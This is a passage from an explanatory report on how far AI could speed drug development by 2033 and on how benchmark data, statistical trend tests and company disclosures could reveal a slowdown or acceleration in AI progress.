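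Amodei has since suggested that trials could take just one year once AI designs better drugs. With design also ten times faster, the path from target to approval would shrink to 3.7 years (author's arithmetic). There is some logic to this, because a drug with a larger effect needs fewer patients. For a trial with two equal groups, a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the number of patients per group is roughly

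$$n=\frac{21}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the drug's effect divided by the usual spread between patients. An effect of 0.3 requires about 230 patients per group, while an effect of 0.6 requires only 58 (author's arithmetic).

A trial with fewer patients can recruit them faster, but doctors still have to follow each one for long enough. The rentosertib trial will last about three years, although each patient takes part for only 52 weeks. Its 47 sites average about seven patients each. If every patient joined on the first day and the analysis took three months, the trial would finish in 15 months (author's arithmetic). Faster recruitment could therefore save more time here than any further improvement in design. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies to Amodei that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress.

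Governments can remove some of the other barriers. COVID-19 vaccines took an average of seven months from the start of trials to emergency authorisation, while the median development time for vaccines approved in the previous five years was nine years and four months. Regulators and companies treated the COVID-19 vaccines as urgent, and the disease was so common that trials quickly recorded enough infections. Few other diseases are both as urgent and as common. US health regulators announced new measures to speed up trials in autumn 2026, but it is too early to measure their effect.

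Simulated trials could help by predicting failures. The start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several high-profile trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were correct, KSL reports. It correctly predicted that Novartis's drug del-desiran would fail, but wrongly expected another Novartis drug, pelacarsen, to succeed. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right 11% of the time, so this is only a promising start. If the method were right five times in six, for good and bad drugs alike, companies that used it to choose drugs for Phase III would raise their success rate there from 58% to 87%, but would also abandon one good drug in six (author's arithmetic).

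Replacing trials altogether is much harder. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, says there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. "Virtual cell" models, which are designed to predict how cells respond to drugs, are a step toward modeling patients. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that some smaller models in molecular biology now outperform much larger ones. For example, it cites a genomics model with 200 million parameters that beat one with 40 billion. This suggests better data and methods may currently help more than additional computing power. Developers would still need trials in people to check whether a simulated patient behaves like a real one.

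### Slow and fast paths to 2033

On a slow path, AI shortens drug design by a year or two, but trials take as long as they do now and fail about as often. Zasocitinib and rentosertib may be on the market by the end of 2033, along with a few other drugs that AI helped to find. Linear interpolation between LEAP's median forecasts for 2030 and 2040 gives an AI-discovered share of new-drug sales of about 11% in 2033 (author's arithmetic). Biologists have far more promising ideas than they can test. Most drugs designed with the models of 2026 and 2027 are still in trials in 2033, and the earliest are only finishing Phase II.

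On a fast path, drugs designed with AI fail much less often, and regulators let companies combine trial phases and recruit patients more quickly. If the three phases together took a third of their present time, a drug begun in November 2026 could be approved in the second half of 2032 (author's arithmetic). Patients with infections and some cancers would benefit first, because doctors can often see within weeks or months whether a treatment works. By then, laboratory biology could be decades ahead of where its old pace would have taken it, as Amodei expects, but medicines for diseases that develop slowly would lag behind. Even if a ten-year trial of a drug to prevent dementia began in January 2027, it could not finish before 2037.

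## What evidence would show a slowdown

A chart of AI progress can go flat even when AI is improving as fast as before. The benchmark may have become too easy, the testers may have changed it, a company may be holding back its next model, or the latest scores may be low by chance.

### What can look like a slowdown

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025) reached 88.7% and 90.2%. The gains were shrinking, but Lee points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. With that ceiling, the share of sound questions the models got wrong fell from 7.1% to 4.6% and then to 3.0%, which is nearly steady progress in log-odds. With a ceiling of 95%, the same scores would show a slight slowdown, and with one of 92%, a slight speed-up (author's arithmetic). This close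 to the ceiling, the result depends on a guess about how many questions are faulty, and only a harder test can show whether progress is slowing.

METR's time horizon saturates differently. Once a model solves some of the longest tasks, its horizon has no clear upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. At a doubling time of four months, going from 8 to 20 hours takes more than five months (author's arithmetic). Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% success, and even more at 95%. Using those higher thresholds would keep an old set of tasks useful for longer, although a few broken tasks distort the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one.

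Changing the test tasks can change the measured trend even if the models stay the same. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the measured doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Another revision could just as easily produce a false slowdown. Testers can avoid this by running old models on the new tasks and comparing only results from the same task set.

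Gaps between releases are also misleading. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Three months without a new record is normal, while six would be the longest wait since GPT-4. Even GPT-4's long lead didn't indicate a lasting slowdown, because growth in the ECI nearly doubled soon afterwards. The next model's score is more informative than the length of the wait. If the score is well below the old trend line, progress has probably slowed, but if it is on the line, the release was just late.

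Chance can make progress appear to slow for a few months. In Epoch AI's list of record models, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025. That is about 7 points a year, half the usual rate. Sixteen days later o3 scored 147.1, which brought the rate since o1 back up to 13 points a year (author's arithmetic).

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same amount at every point on the scale. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so a trend that bends on one scale may be straight on another. This is a good reason not to rely on any single scale. But computing power does have a natural unit, and Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less of it developers need each year to reach a fixed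 score. If the amount needed once halved every year and now halves every two years, algorithms are improving more slowly, whatever the score means.

### Testing for a change of trend

The simplest statistical test compares a straight line with a line that bends once:

$$y=a+bt\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

Here $y$ is a model's score, $t$ its release date and $\tau$ the date of the bend. The slope is $b$ before that date and $b+c$ after it, so a negative $c$ means a slowdown. The bent line always fits at least as well, because it has two extra numbers to adjust. A common way to correct for this is the Bayesian information criterion:

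$$\mathrm{BIC}=n\ln\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n}+k\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of models, $\mathrm{RSS}$ the sum of the squared errors and $k$ the number of values the fit can adjust. The line with the lower BIC wins. With 20 models, the bent line has to reduce the squared errors by at least 26%, and with 10 models by at least 37% (author's arithmetic).

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI used this comparison to produce one of eight candidate curves. The others were a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that get steeper over time. Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores that weren't used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors over the next six months. Then it added one more model and repeated the process. It also dropped individual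 data points to see whether a different curve would predict best, and ran the analysis on four versions of the data. One version filled in the days between record models, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

The pair of lines gave the best predictions for the ECI, METR's 50% horizon and the mathematics index, while a single straight line was best for WeirdML. Several of the steepening curves did almost as well on the first three measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

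In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and METR's horizon 40% faster in October 2024. These dates are fairly close, given that new records are only a few months apart, and the first reasoning models came out between them, in September 2024. But the two estimates of the speedup differ by more than a factor of two, so the evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is stronger than the evidence about how much. AI-assisted research is an unlikely cause, because AI companies only began to rely heavily on coding agents later.

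Epoch AI designed the study to look for acceleration, and five of its eight curves can't flatten. Anyone who repeats it to look for a slowdown should add curves that can flatten. So far there is little sign that those would fit the data better, since the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024.

The test also can't detect a slowdown in domains its measures leave out, mostly those outside programming and mathematics. The ECI is somewhat broader, since Epoch AI calculates it from 59 benchmarks, including chess puzzles and factual questions. But none of them involves driving a car, cleaning a kitchen or treating a patient, so a break in the ECI would be weak evidence about progress at those tasks.

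### How long detection takes

Suppose the time horizon's doubling time lengthens from 4 months to 8. After $m$ months, the old path and the new one differ by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{m/4}}{2^{m/8}}=2^{m/8}$$

The faster and slower paths differ by a factor of two after 8 months and a factor of four after 16. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 3.5 either side of its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If a later model's estimate falls exactly on the slower path and its interval is equally wide, the interval excludes the faster path only after about 15 months, when the gap between the paths ($2^{m/8}$ after $m$ months) exceeds 3.5. If the estimate came out slightly high, its interval would still include the faster path at that point, so an 80% chance of detecting the change takes about 21 months (author's arithmetic).

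Measuring several models or narrowing the intervals shortens the time needed to detect a slowdown. The table shows how many months it takes for the average of the measurements to exclude the faster path, if that average falls exactly on the slower one. The figures are the author's calculations and assume the starting horizon is known exactly.

| 95% interval for each model | One model | Four models, independent errors | Four models, half of the error variance shared |
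|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3.5 either way | 15 | 7 | 12 |
| Factor of 2 either way | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Factor of 1.5 either way | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The last column is more realistic because the models all attempt the same tasks, and an unusually easy task raises every model's score. With half of the variance shared and the widest interval, even a hundred models would take about 10 months, so better tasks help more than additional models.

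Companies also release record models over time, not four at once. If a new one came out every three months, each with an uncertainty interval as wide as that of Claude Opus 4.6 and with independent errors, a line fitted to the results would exclude the faster path at the fourth release, after 12 months (author's arithmetic).

The ECI could show a slowdown sooner. If its growth fell from 14 points a year to 7, scores would fall behind the old trend by 7 points a year. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are about 1.4 points either way for o1 and 2.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so if measurement error were the only noise, the change would be visible after two to four months (author's arithmetic). But Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false alarm after three and a half months, because models vary around the trend by more than their measurement error. A safer minimum is six to 12 months, with several new records.

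Once time horizons reach several weeks, a sudden change in their growth may also be hard to interpret without other measures. Cotra argues that few tasks are year-long by nature and that most large software projects may be many smaller ones. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any length by dividing up the work, and the measured horizon could rise sharply without a comparable improvement in the models. She doubts this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

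### Signs to look for

The thresholds and dates in the next two tables are the author's judgements. The first table lists possible signs of a slowdown and one sign that an apparent slowdown is not real.

| Observation | What it would suggest | What else could explain it | When it would be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best public ECI score grows by less than 7 points a year | Slower progress on checkable work | Withheld models or saturated benchmarks | 6 to 12 months after the change |
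| Agents' success on OpenAI's real research tasks stays flat | AI's help with research has stalled | Researchers delegate harder tasks | In the next one or two reports |
| Compute grows more slowly but scores keep rising as before | A slowdown to come, or better algorithms making up for it | Chips bought earlier still benefit new models | 1 to 2 years after compute slows |
| Each tenfold increase in compute adds fewer ECI points | Diminishing returns | More compute goes to customers or safety monitoring | After about a year, mostly to the companies |
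| Scores on judgement tasks stay flat for three model generations | A lower rate of improvement, in addition to a lower level | Too few tasks or stricter graders | After 2 years or more |
| Unreleased models are far ahead of public ones | Late releases, with progress continuing | Internal scores that aren't comparable with public ones | Only when a company shares its data |

The next table lists signs of acceleration.

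| Observation | What it would suggest | What else could explain it | When it would be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best public ECI score grows by more than 20 points a year | General acceleration on checkable work | A company releases several withheld models together | 6 to 12 months after the change |
| Progress continues at the old rate after compute and staff stop growing | AI is doing more of the research | Delayed benefits of earlier spending | 1 to 2 years after growth stops |
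| Judgement tasks improve with every model generation | Skills carry over from checkable work | Developers train on similar tasks | After 2 years or more |
| WeirdML scores begin to rise faster | Acceleration beyond the tasks developers train for | Developers start training for such tests | After about a year |

OpenAI's task data could show early on whether progress is slowing. If the log-odds of agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks keep rising as they did between March and October 2026, the success rate will climb from 46% to about 71% in May 2027. At half that rate of increase, it would reach 59%. A sample of 400 tasks would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish the two outcomes (author's arithmetic). The changing mix of tasks is a bigger problem than sampling error. In September, OpenAI said it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate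 to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If researchers keep giving the models harder work as they improve, the success rate could stay flat even while AI does more of the research.

Slower compute growth would test the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. They expect algorithmic progress to take months to adjust, and training a new model adds further delay. If compute growth halved and the horizon was still doubling at its old rate two years later, their assumption that compute limits research would probably be wrong. One possible reason would be that AI systems were doing more of the research.

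A lasting fall in the number of ECI points gained for each tenfold increase in compute would suggest diminishing returns. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so that number is about 23 if compute grows fourfold a year (author's arithmetic). A rising cost per point isn't a warning sign by itself, because it is already happening while progress holds steady. OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling every year while the frontier's yearly gain has stayed the same, so each point costs about three times as much as the year before.

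Watching many signs at once also makes false alarms more likely. If ten independent measures each had a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a slowdown, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. Convincing evidence would need to show results on measures that use different tasks falling below trend at about the same time, and later models also falling below the old trend.

### Who can see the evidence

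Much of the best evidence is inside the companies, and it can support a different conclusion from the public record. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), writes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, the rate of progress had not changed. The unreleased models ruled out that conclusion. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR saw scores for three internal models better than any public one.

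Unreleased models could hide a slowdown. If a company's internal models were six months ahead of its public ones and its research then stalled, it could keep releasing better models at the usual pace for six months, or at half the pace for a year. Outsiders would then need more months to detect the change, so they might learn of the stall more than a year after the company's staff did.

Companies also have reasons to publish selectively. Chan and colleagues expect them to share strong benchmark results voluntarily, but weak ones could go unreported. Newsroom America notes that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and news of a slowdown could lower their price. But a company may also have reasons to play down an acceleration. Anthropic has said it will strengthen its protection against theft and its monitoring of AI development by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in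 one, so admitting it has reached that point would oblige it to have those measures in place.

The most useful addition to published scores would be the date each model finished training. Analysts could then plot progress against that date, so a late release would not look like a slowdown. The Indian Express lists such dates for three of Anthropic's internal models, so some disclosure is possible. Companies could also publish results for old models on every new set of tasks.

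OpenAI has recently proposed another measure, according to Zvi, in *AI #196*. It published the perplexity of its models in pre-training over time, asked other companies to do the same and suggested using this to track the pace of AI progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next and $N$ is the number of words. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. The measure can be very precise, because a test can include millions of words, but companies would need to use the same text for their results to be comparable. It also misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. If perplexity improved more slowly, that would show a slowdown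 in pre-training but not necessarily in what models can do.

Some data are too commercially sensitive to publish, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Suitable figures include how companies divide their computing power between activities and what share of research spending goes to computing power. Outside researchers can already estimate staff numbers and some uses of computing power from public sources.

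OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Naam argues that Anthropic in particular should publish far more, and credits Google with starting to follow OpenAI's example. Google has published its agents' success rates on real tasks for only one period, so outsiders will need figures for at least one more to estimate how quickly the agents are improving.
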